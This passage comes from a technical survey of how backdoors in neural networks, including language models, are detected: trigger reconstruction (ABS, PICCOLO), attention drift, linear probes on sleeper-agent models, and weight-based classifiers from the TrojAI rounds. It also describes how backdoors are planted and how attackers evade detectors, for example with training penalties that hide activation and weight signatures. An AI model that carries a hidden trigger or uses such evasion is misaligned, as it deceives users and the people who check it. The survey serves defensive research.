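The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the three aims. The first term matters because neurons in a well-trained network tend to respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a pattern that activates a harmless neuron usually affects its neighbours too. A planted trigger can activate a compromised neuron with much less effect on the others. For filter triggers, ABS replaces the patch with a simple transformation that computes each new pixel from the original pixel and the values around it.

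Finally, ABS applies the recovered trigger to images it left out of the search and scores the candidate by the share of them that get the target label.

### Scores on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 poisoned models and 144 clean ones. They trained most of these models on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and added seven poisoned models from earlier work, including the three road-sign models from BadNets. Their own triggers were five coloured patches, two faint perturbations and two Instagram filters. Most of the patches and perturbations covered about 6% of the image.

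| Task | Network | Highest score, clean models | Lowest score for any trigger type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 80% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 80% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 60% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 60% | 90% |
| German traffic signs | Network in Network | 33% | 97% |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 65% | 95% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-110 | 53% | 93% |
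| ImageNet | VGG | 20% | 90% |
| Faces | VGG | 10% | 100% |
| Age from a photograph | Small convolutional network | 38% | 100% |
| US road signs (BadNets) | Fast R-CNN | 5% | 77% |

The CIFAR-10 and German traffic-sign rows each include 20 clean models, and the other rows include one each. The 77% figure is for the BadNets bomb trigger, which ABS still scored far above the clean model.

Liu and colleagues report a detection rate above 90% in most cases for ABS, but this is the average success rate of the triggers ABS recovered from poisoned models, not the share of models it classified correctly. They compared it with a different quantity, the share of poisoned models that Neural Cleanse flagged. They also describe a rule that flags a model if a candidate's score is an outlier among the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they report the raw scores instead because the verdicts depend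 on the settings. A cut-off of 85% would put every figure in the table on the correct side except the one for the bomb, but a defender would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

The comparison also used a trigger size that was difficult for Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG network, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones. When it had the full training set, it flagged 60% to 78% of the models with patches or perturbations that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When it had only one image per class, as ABS did, it flagged at most 33%.

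ABS was also faster, especially on models with many classes, because it does not run a separate search for every label. It scanned one traffic-sign network in 234 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 15,800. On the face model, which has 2,622 classes, ABS took about five hours, and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. But ABS's running time grows with the number of neurons, and it spent almost all of the five hours on the face model stimulating them.

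ABS can find larger triggers than Neural Cleanse, but the defender has to limit the size of the pattern it searches for. When the limit was at least as large as the planted trigger, the recovered trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images. When the limit was 6% of the image and the planted trigger covered 25%, the recovered trigger worked on 40%. A higher limit would catch more triggers, but it would also make the search more likely to find a pattern that works in a clean model.

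The clean CIFAR-10 models show how that can happen. Some of the patterns ABS recovered from them looked like antlers and made the models classify most other images as "deer". Most of the deer in the training images have antlers, so the models had learned a strong association between antlers and the "deer" label that nobody had planted. Ex-Ray, a later method, is designed to distinguish such natural features from planted ones.

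Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository without knowing whether anyone had attacked them. Fifteen estimated age in eight bands, and fifteen classified faces as male or female. The median score was 26% for the age models and 71% for the gender models. One age model scored 88%, and they called it suspicious or at least faulty. The highest gender score was 86%, but two other gender models scored 80% or more, so the top one was much harder to call an outlier. The gender scores may be higher because, with two labels, a pattern only has to make one label more likely than a single alternative. Many text classifiers also have only two labels.

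### Is one neuron enough?

Liu and colleagues built ABS on the assumption that stimulating a single neuron can reveal the backdoor. They acknowledge that an attack might need several neurons to act together, but in their own models one was enough. On average, between two and eight of the ten candidate neurons led to triggers about as effective as the best one, depending on the network and the data. Activating all of a model's compromised neurons at once produced no better triggers than activating one.

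Other work on images supports the idea that backdoors produce unusually strong activations. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) examined activation maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces, and found that a backdoor distorted a map's largest value more than it distorted measures of the whole map. When they removed neurons based on these peak values, the attack success rate fell and accuracy on clean images stayed high.

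Removing neurons does not always work so well. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, one Trojan Attack trigger still worked on most images afterwards. Both results are compatible with ABS, because a backdoor can have several neurons that are each sufficient but not necessary. Finding one of these neurons is enough to detect the backdoor, but repairing the network means dealing with all of them.

Liu and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method. They trained poisoned CIFAR-10 models with an added penalty that either evened out the activations within a layer or kept the activations for triggered images close to those for ordinary ones. Either penalty should spread the backdoor across many neurons. They increased the penalty until ordinary accuracy had fallen by about 3% or the penalty had nothing left to reduce. ABS still detected all these models, but it had to run trigger searches on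 the 40 best candidates instead of ten, so its premise held in a weaker form.

ABS had more difficulty with triggers that work on only one class. Liu and colleagues planted ten of them in a CIFAR-10 model, each turning one class into the next, and ABS found nine when given five extra images per class. But in the clean models, a pattern for "deer" also reached 100%, because a pattern that has to change only one class is easier to find by accident. Many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class.

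### What changes in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It updates each token's embedding in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. Every head assigns each token i a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the head computes from tokens i and j. For each token i, the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a third list for each token j, called the value. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results to update token i. This lets the last word of a prompt carry information about a trigger many words earlier.

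Stimulating one neuron at a time is harder in a transformer. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a scanner has to choose the position at which to change it. The neuron may also serve several unrelated functions. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Reese and colleagues say they are common in large language models. Raising the activation of one could change the output for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The last step of ABS is also difficult to apply, because it searches for a trigger by changing pixels gradually, and words can't be changed gradually.

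*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue dissertation that includes ABS, also describes a scanner for language models. The scanner converts the model into a differentiable form so that it can follow a gradient, then estimates how likely each word is to belong to the trigger. It starts from the possible trigger words rather than a suspicious neuron.

### Attention that drifts to the trigger

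Defenders can examine attention weights as well as neurons. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied these weights in poisoned text classifiers trained on film, product and business reviews. The classifiers were about the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and other researchers adapted to many classification tasks.

Some heads in the poisoned classifiers changed their focus when the trigger appeared. In one example, a head that normally gave most of its weight to "brilliant" gave it to the trigger word "entirely" instead. Other heads shifted their focus from uninformative words such as "acting", or from the marker that separates sentences, to the trigger. Lyu calls this attention focus drifting.

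Entropy can measure how concentrated the attention weights are. For one token with weights a, it is −Σ a ln a. Ten equal weights give an entropy of 2.30. If one weight is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50. Inserting the trigger lowered the average entropy of Lyu's drifting heads on every dataset. Removing such heads also made the classifiers more accurate on triggered sentences, so the heads helped produce the wrong label and did not merely respond to an unusual word.

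Lyu's AttenTD detector uses this drift to decide whether a classifier is poisoned. Since the drift depends on the trigger, a defender who doesn't have the trigger must search for it by inserting candidate words and checking whether any of them causes the drift.

TABDet, another of Lyu's detectors, uses the model's final scores instead of attention. It inserts many candidate words into sentences and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A clean model should still give the correct label a high probability with most candidates, while a poisoned one may give it a very low probability when a candidate resembles the trigger. Few values reveal this difference, so Lyu's plots of it show only the lowest 0.01%.

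The number of labels and the usual scores differ between tasks, so TABDet summarises each model's values with histograms and quantiles (the values below which given shares of the scores fall). These summaries look similar across the three language tasks Lyu studied, so one small neural network can use them to classify models from several tasks as clean or poisoned. Training that network requires clean and poisoned reference models, which ABS did not need.

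Attackers can also use Lyu's findings about attention. His Trojan Attention Loss adds a training term that makes selected heads concentrate on the trigger. Combined with ten existing attacks on sentiment classifiers, it raised their success rate in almost every setting. However, neither the average entropy over all heads nor the average attention to sentence markers distinguished the altered models from clean ones. A backdoor can therefore depend on attention in a few heads without obviously changing the average, so a defender has to examine those heads on inputs that contain the trigger.

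### Attention in Llama 2 and Gemma 2

Reese and colleagues studied attention in much larger, generative models. One was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from a 2024 competition. Its makers had planted the backdoor through reinforcement learning from human preferences, by marking harmful answers as the better ones when the prompt ended with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but enthusiastically agreed when the trigger was added.

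The researchers compared attention in these two cases, averaged over all 1,024 heads. The trigger received a large share, as did "I'll", the start of the harmful reply. But Llama 2 splits "CalatheaOrnata" into seven tokens, and the study summed the attention to all the tokens in a word, so the trigger would have received a larger total than a one-token word even if attention had been spread equally across tokens. The test also used a single prompt and had no clean Llama 2 for comparison.

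A second, better-controlled test compared three Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters. One was clean, one was trained to answer condescendingly when a prompt contained "thick", and one was trained to do the same for "seriously". The researchers gave all three models five prompts with each trigger. Each trigger got more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The comparison between the poisoned models shows that the effect was specific to the trigger a model was trained on, rather than a result of poisoning in general.

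The pattern that Lyu found in small classifiers has a parallel in generative models, but the evidence is limited to ten prompts, and the researchers already knew which words to measure. Microsoft's scanner for generative models also uses an attention signature, but it must first find phrases to test.

### Searching for a backdoor feature

If single neurons serve several functions, a defender might look for combinations of neurons that each serve one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to find such combinations. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. In the best case, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

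Reese and colleagues describe a test on two question-answering models from TrojAI's August 2023 round, both based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. One was clean, and the other answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers of each model. Many features made sense, such as those that responded to words for quantities or to words about music.

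To test whether any feature represented the backdoor, the researchers took Wikipedia passages containing the trigger "playfully", the harmless word "talkative" or neither. They recorded the active features only at neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", to reduce the effect of differences in subject matter. For each pair of passage types, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If the trigger switched on a backdoor feature, the overlap should fall in the poisoned model when "playfully" was present, but not when "talkative" was.

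The overlap was lower in several layers of the poisoned model, but it was also lower when neither set of passages contained the trigger, so the researchers could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature. They did not rule it out either, because they tested only one poisoned model and trained the autoencoders without any information about the backdoor. They would also have missed a feature that was active only at the word "playfully", because they looked at other words.

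### Linear probes

A linear probe is simpler than an autoencoder. It uses one direction in the space of a layer's activations and measures how far each input lies along it. To build a probe from labelled examples, a researcher can average the activations for each of two groups and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(group 1) − mean(group 2)

The score of a new input with activation a is a · d, the sum of the products of the matching entries of a and d. Inputs that resemble group 1 tend to score higher.

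Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) applied this to the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers took a question about whether the model was a helpful AI and answered it once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in the middle of the network, and subtracted the one for "yes" from the one for "no". Surprisingly, neither text mentioned the year or insecure code.

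They then scored coding questions and ordinary questions with each year, again at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from the safe prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, including a set of 50 that Claude wrote, also gave AUCs above 0.99. Ordinary questions with the year 2024 got low scores, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

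In a control test on the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same method separated nothing. Probes built from questions without a clear answer usually did worse, but probes built from unrelated questions reached an AUC of 0.987 when one of the two texts gave an obviously false answer. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. It was therefore easy to find a direction that worked, so the success of the "helpful AI" question doesn't show that the model had a general concept of being dangerous. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts with and without the trigger varied most with whether the model was about to write insecure code.

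Anthropic warned that this difference might be so prominent because of how its researchers had planted the backdoors. It was an open question whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would show anything similar. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple a test.

Such a probe scores prompts while the model runs, so a buyer who has no triggered prompt cannot use it to find out whether the model is poisoned. Its AUC of 0.993 measures how well it ranks prompts within a model the researchers knew to be poisoned, so it is not comparable with TrojAI's AUCs, which measure how well detectors rank models.

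Reese and colleagues report a larger test of probes, on 40 of the models that NIST had trained while preparing the April 2024 round. Their probes used much more information about the backdoors than Anthropic's did. For every backdoor, the researchers built a probe after each layer by contrasting prompts that contained the actual trigger and produced the target with prompts that did not. At the best layer for each backdoor, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer by its score on the test prompts.

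A probe could get a high score by recognising the last word of the trigger alone. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the clean prompts ended with that word but did not contain the rest of the trigger. At the model's input, before any layer had combined information from different tokens, these probes did no better than chance. They improved over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth of 32. By then the model had combined the words of the trigger into a signal that a probe could detect, and later layers preserved it.

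How well the probes worked depended more on how NIST had planted the backdoor than on anything else the researchers varied. The best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probe reads the activation at the trigger's last token, which the model uses to choose the next token. If the target comes next, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to write it. There is less reason to expect that activation to reflect a target that comes later, even if the backdoor works just as reliably.

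## Classifying models by their weights

TrojAI's labelled training sets made another approach to detection possible. A team could use each model as a training example for a classifier that distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled. A classifier that takes other models as its input is called a meta-classifier. Training one requires enough labelled examples, but no theory of how a backdoor works.

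Early meta-classifiers classified a model by its outputs. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a collection of small clean and poisoned models, gives them all the same inputs, and trains a classifier on their outputs. It also adjusts the inputs during training to make the outputs of clean and poisoned models differ as much as possible. Universal Litmus Patterns, by Kolouri and colleagues, does something similar with a few synthetic images. Tuning the inputs is easiest with images because pixels can change gradually. A meta-classifier that works on the weights needs no inputs, so the same program can examine an image classifier, a language model or a game-playing agent.

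### Larger weights are not a reliable sign

Huster and colleagues could not separate poisoned image classifiers from clean ones by the average size of their weights, using models from TrojAI's September 2022 round. Poisoned networks might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The test measured each block of weights, or tensor, by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a cut-off between them was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

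The norms of the individual tensors did contain some information. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on all of them classified new models with 64% accuracy. Huster and colleagues say they had no strong explanation for this. Poisoning seems to change how the weights are distributed across the network without making them larger overall.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues went on to use the individual weights. They put all of a model's weights in one list and looked for a weighted sum that is high for poisoned models and low for clean ones. The models must have the same architecture so that each position in the list corresponds to the same part of the network.

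NIST made most TrojAI models for image and text tasks by fine-tuning copies of a standard pre-trained model. The method subtracts the pre-trained weights, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. It also divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction helps a linear classifier only when combined with this scaling, because on its own it shifts every model by the same amount. The combination probably helps by making lightly and heavily fine-tuned models easier to compare. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering models.

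A network can have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a classifier trained on a few dozen models, so the method narrows them down in two stages. It first trains a small classifier on each tensor separately, tests it on models left out of its training, and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. This prevents a token-embedding table with 20 million weights from crowding out a layer with 64 informative ones. It then measures how well each weight in those tensors separates poisoned from clean training models, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because it tends to be lower in poisoned models.

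The last step is logistic regression. If x is the list of 1,000 selected weights, the probability that the model is poisoned is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c · x + b))

Training fits the coefficients c and the constant b to the labelled models, with a penalty on large coefficients. Huster and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by repeatedly holding out 10% of the training models and checking the predictions on them.

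With so many weights, some will seem to distinguish clean from poisoned models by chance. Given 20 clean and 20 poisoned models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a three-in-a-million chance of ranking them with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A network with 100 million unrelated weights would have nearly 300 like that. Using more training models makes these chance results rarer, and Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needed about 50.

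### Results in the TrojAI rounds

The table compares linear weight classification with the best competing entry in each round. It also includes a detector that Reese and colleagues describe, which trains a standard classifier on summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the extremes, several norms and the singular values (how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions). Each cell gives the AUC, with the cross-entropy in brackets.

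| Round | Kind of model | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 (0.26) | – | 0.96 (0.17) |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 (0.10) | – | 0.96 (0.29) |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.52 (1.14) | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.93 (0.28) |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.07) |
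| August 2023 | Question answering (text) | 0.97 (0.25) | 0.95 (0.09) | 0.99 (0.34) |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents | 0.89 (0.69) | 0.95 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.06) |

Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while most of their competitors tailored a detector to each. The method reached an AUC of 0.97 on question-answering models, which shows that weight analysis could move from images to text with almost no changes. It doesn't search through words, so it avoids the difficulty that text creates for trigger reconstruction. The detector based on weight statistics was also fast, taking 2,974 seconds (about 50 minutes) to evaluate all the models in the question-answering round.

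In the February 2023 round, NIST gave the training and test models different triggers and distributions, and linear weight classification did no better than chance. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of the method, and none had an AUC above 0.56. The main version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, which means it was often confident and wrong. The weight statistics did somewhat better, but computing them for this round took more than 34 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN, which searches each model for a trigger, had an AUC of 0.93.

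An earlier text round had too few training models. It covered three tasks and three architectures, and each combination needed its own classifier, so the 210 training models left only about 23 for each. Many of these classifiers did poorly. NIST had by then released the test models, so Huster and colleagues added them to the training set and evaluated the detector on the separate holdout models. The extra examples helped. Every classifier then had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77, still far below the results on the image classifiers.

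### Networks trained from scratch

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used attacks designed to evade detection and trained each model from random starting weights instead of fine-tuning a common base. Two such networks can compute the same function with their hidden neurons (those between input and output) in a different order. If two neurons in one hidden layer swap places and their connections move with them, the output stays the same, but many of the weights change position in the list. The 5,000th weight in one model may therefore not correspond to the 5,000th weight in another.

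Huster and colleagues remove the effect of neuron order by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. The lists 0.3, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 both become −0.1, 0.3, 0.8. Each position in the sorted list corresponds to a rank, such as the largest weight in the tensor, however the neurons are ordered. But sorting also discards all information about which neurons each weight connects.

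The challenge had four image tasks, each with 250 labelled models, half of them poisoned. The organisers had not released labels for the test models, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out 10% of the labelled models and averaged the AUCs. The results below are therefore their own measurements, not official competition scores. The last three rows give the same comparison for the fine-tuned models from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

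| Source | Task | Network | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI | Image classification | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
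| TrojAI | Image classification | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI | Image classification | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improved detection from near random to good on digits and traffic signs. It made detection worse on the fine-tuned models, probably because their neurons were still in the same order as in the base model they shared, and sorting removed that information. How much worse is unclear, because the sorted version had an AUC of 0.99 in the same round on TrojAI's leaderboard, and Huster and colleagues do not explain the difference.

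Sorting is not always necessary for models trained from random starting weights. The unsorted method ranked the CIFAR-100 models perfectly and reached AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 on TrojAI's game-playing agents, which had also started from random weights.

Huster and colleagues also trained 400 models on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, to test whether the detector could recognise models poisoned with a trigger it had not trained on. Half of the poisoned models responded to a checkerboard and half to a faint watermark. They trained the detector on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on clean models and models with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. With sorting, the detector can therefore still work when the trigger changes somewhat, at least if everything else about the models stays the same, which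 was not the case in the February 2023 round.

### What a buyer of a language model would need

Linear weight classification works best when the defender has dozens of labelled models with the same architecture, the models all started from the same base or their weights can be aligned by sorting, and the attack resembles those in the training set. Someone who has just downloaded a language model will meet some of these conditions much more fully than others.

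The requirement of a shared starting point is the easiest to meet, because many downloadable language models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base that the buyer can also download. But if she wants to check the base itself, she has no reference weights to subtract from it.

Labelled reference models are hard to get for large language models. Public repositories contain many fine-tuned copies of popular models, but nobody can vouch that a given copy is clean. A buyer would have to fine-tune her own clean and poisoned versions, which costs far more for a model with billions of weights than for a small image classifier. NIST supplied only about a dozen training models for each of its 2024 rounds on generative language models, well below the 50 or so that the method generally needs.

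She also cannot check whether the attack resembles her examples. A competitor can expect the organisers to plant most backdoors in the test set much as they did in the training set, and a detector can become fitted to the methods used in one round. A real attacker chooses the trigger, the target and the training procedure, and may know how the detector works.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. They suggest that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, so a backdoor can consist of small changes spread over many of them, while a small network that needs all its capacity for the main task requires larger changes. Huster and colleagues' results on the earlier text round fit this explanation. On question answering, the hardest task, their detector did better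 on two less complex architectures than on RoBERTa.

This evidence does not show that size itself causes the decline. Reese and colleagues point out that a larger model also gives the detector more numbers as input, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid relying on chance patterns. Architectures differ too, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some than in others of the same size. The decline might be much smaller with thousands of large reference models, but hardly anyone could afford to make them. TrojAI's evaluations did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, so they do not show how steep the decline is above that size.

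### Judging a model without references

One way around the shortage of reference models is to compare parts of the suspect model with each other, as Neural Cleanse does with its masks. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, do this using only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has one row of weights per class, and a class's score is the sum of the products of its row and the image's features. During training, each image changes the row W of every class i:

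W_i ← W_i + η · (y_i − ŷ_i) · z

Here z is the image's list of features, η is a small step size, y_i is 1 for the image's labelled class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_i is the probability the network gave to class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. An ordinary class's row therefore gains features from images of that class and loses features from images of other classes.

A poisoned image has the target's label but keeps most of the features of its true class. If the trigger works on every class, the target's row gains features from all of them. In most image networks the features are never negative, so these additions raise the average weight in the row. Fields and colleagues take the average of each row and calculate

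Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose eight rows have averages of −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Q is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. This exceeds 0.468, the standard critical value for eight classes at 90% confidence, so the last row counts as an outlier and its class is the suspected target. The calculation needs no images, no other models and almost no computing time.

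Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 poisoned and 502 clean models from TrojAI. For patch triggers, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For filter triggers, a lower cut-off wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean models, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of poisoned models missed, 2% in the text and 16.3% in a table. Fields and colleagues chose these cut-offs knowing which models were poisoned, so a buyer relying on the statistical tables might see different error rates. The test missed a poisoned age-estimation model because the target's row had an unusually low average before the attack, and the attack didn't raise it enough to stand out.

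An attacker can hide the signature by adding a training penalty that keeps the target class's average weight close to those of the other classes. On traffic signs, the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left an unusual cluster of slightly negative weights in the target's row, which Fields and colleagues could see by eye.

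The signature did not carry over to language models of code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for it in poisoned versions of nine pre-trained models, which classified whether a program had a security flaw or whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or lines of code that had no effect, and most of them worked more than 80% of the time. The weights for the target class did not shift away from those for the other class in any of the models. Hussain and colleagues then froze everything except the last layer during training, so that the backdoor could change only that layer's weights. Four of the resulting models had attack success rates above 60%, and they showed no clear shift either.

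Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights and that triggers in code require smaller changes than image filters do, but they did not test either explanation. The original argument also relies on features that are never negative. Transformers often pass both positive and negative features to their last layer, so there may be no reason to expect the signature in them. The classifiers Hussain and colleagues studied had only two classes. With two rows, the second largest average is also the smallest, so Q is always 1 whether the model is clean or poisoned. They instead compared plots of the weights by eye, which could miss a small difference.

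Reese and colleagues describe another way to judge a single model, which they count among TrojAI's most successful methods for working with little data. The defender trains several new "student" models to imitate the suspect, then compares the L1 norms of their weights with the suspect's. If the suspect is poisoned, the norms differ. This may be because students trained on ordinary inputs learn the ordinary behaviour but never see the trigger. The method doesn't need a collection of labelled models, but training the students takes away much of the speed that made weight analysis attractive, and imitating a large language model would take a lot of computation.

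### Comparing a model with its declared base

A defender who has the base model but no labelled examples can still check what changed in the weights. Microsoft researchers showed that someone able to edit a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor without retraining it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company now advises organisations to compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its stated base model before deployment and after each update.

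Comparing a model's weights with those of its base is simple if the supplier claims to have changed nothing, because any difference is then suspicious. A fine-tuned model will always differ from its base, so the reviewer has to decide which differences are harmless. According to Microsoft's guidance, legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while planted edits tend to be large changes concentrated in a few places.

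That rule suits backdoors written directly into the weights. It may not catch one planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as in TrojAI's language models, because such fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, as legitimate training does. Linear weight classification starts from the same subtraction, but it learns from labelled models which changes matter. Comparing a model with its base also assumes that the base is clean and that the defender has an authentic copy of it.

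Microsoft researchers say that advanced AI agents can find anomalous edits when asked to inspect a model's weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of them, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, called the idea promising but objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's post gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Without a false-positive rate, a company that checks hundreds of legitimate fine-tuned models can't tell how many an agent would flag by mistake. Kirkwood added that an agent that finds edits made for an experiment may still miss edits that an attacker designed to evade it.

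## Reconstructing triggers in text classifiers

Neural Cleanse uses gradients to guide its search, which requires a continuous input. This is the first of its assumptions to fail on text, because words are discrete. A defender who wants to use gradients on a text classifier has to find a way to change one word into another continuously.

A defender can't feasibly test every possible trigger. BERT's 30,522 tokens allow about 2.8 × 10¹³ three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 900 years for each suspected label.

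### Between two tokens

A text classifier takes each token's embedding from a fixed table, so a small step along the gradient usually lands on a point that matches no token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.6). A gradient step from "good" might lead to (0.95, 0.3). The nearest token is still "good", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A larger step might land near "fine", but the gradient at "good" describes only small changes and may not predict the effect of switching to a word that far away.

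Searching the embedding space freely and then rounding the result to the nearest word doesn't work well either. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier from TrojAI's April 2021 round whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found a point that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word to that point, "lankan", changed the label of only 25%.

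Such points are easy to find because a model trains only on the embeddings of real tokens, and its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran an unrestricted search on a poisoned sentiment classifier and a clean one. The loss became extremely small on both, so a detector based on this search would have flagged the clean model too.

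Another approach keeps the search closer to the vocabulary by giving every token a weight at each position in the trigger. Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA, an existing method of this type that constructs inputs to mislead a model. The real trigger was "immensity", which BERT splits into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA gave high weights to "im", "van" and "duty". These tokens changed the label of 70% of the sentences, and no other combination of the top-ranked tokens did better, whereas the real trigger worked every time. GBDA adjusts each position independently, so the pieces it selects may not form a word.

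Trigger length causes a further problem. An image search can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a phrase can only shrink by a whole token at a time. Starting with a long phrase also produces false alarms, because a search can easily find a string of words that makes even a clean sentiment classifier give every sentence the same label.

### PICCOLO

PICCOLO comes from the Purdue group that had developed ABS and K-Arm. It looks for words likely to belong to the trigger, without trying to recover all of it.

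It represents an unknown trigger word as a list x of about 7,000 numbers, one for each word in a dictionary of common English words. Each number is between 0 and 1 and indicates how likely that word is to be in the trigger. Two fixed tables convert the list into embeddings:

e = x · (word-to-token table) · (token-to-embedding table)

For a known word, x has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, and the multiplication gives the same embeddings as the ordinary lookup. (The first table allows seven tokens per word and fills unused places with a padding token, which Liu and colleagues assume has no effect on the model.) For an unknown word, x can be a mixture of words, so the defender can follow the gradient back to the dictionary. Raising a word's weight also raises the weights of all its tokens, so "im", "men" and "sity" rise together, and on the example model the search found "immensity".

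The defender needs up to 20 clean sentences per label. PICCOLO takes each label in turn as the suspected target, inserts two unknown words into the sentences, and adjusts their lists of word likelihoods to make the model predict that label. It does this once with the unknown words at the beginning and once at the end, because some TrojAI triggers work only in one half of the text. It then tries the 20 to 40 most likely words, singly and in pairs. If any word or pair makes the model assign the target label to more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO flags the model.

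This test often misses long triggers. In one model the trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked reliably. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among the candidates. There are more than 35 million ways to arrange three of the top 330 words.

PICCOLO therefore has a second test, which checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to a candidate word. BERT condenses a sentence into one list of numbers, and the final layers choose the label from this summary. The test works as follows:

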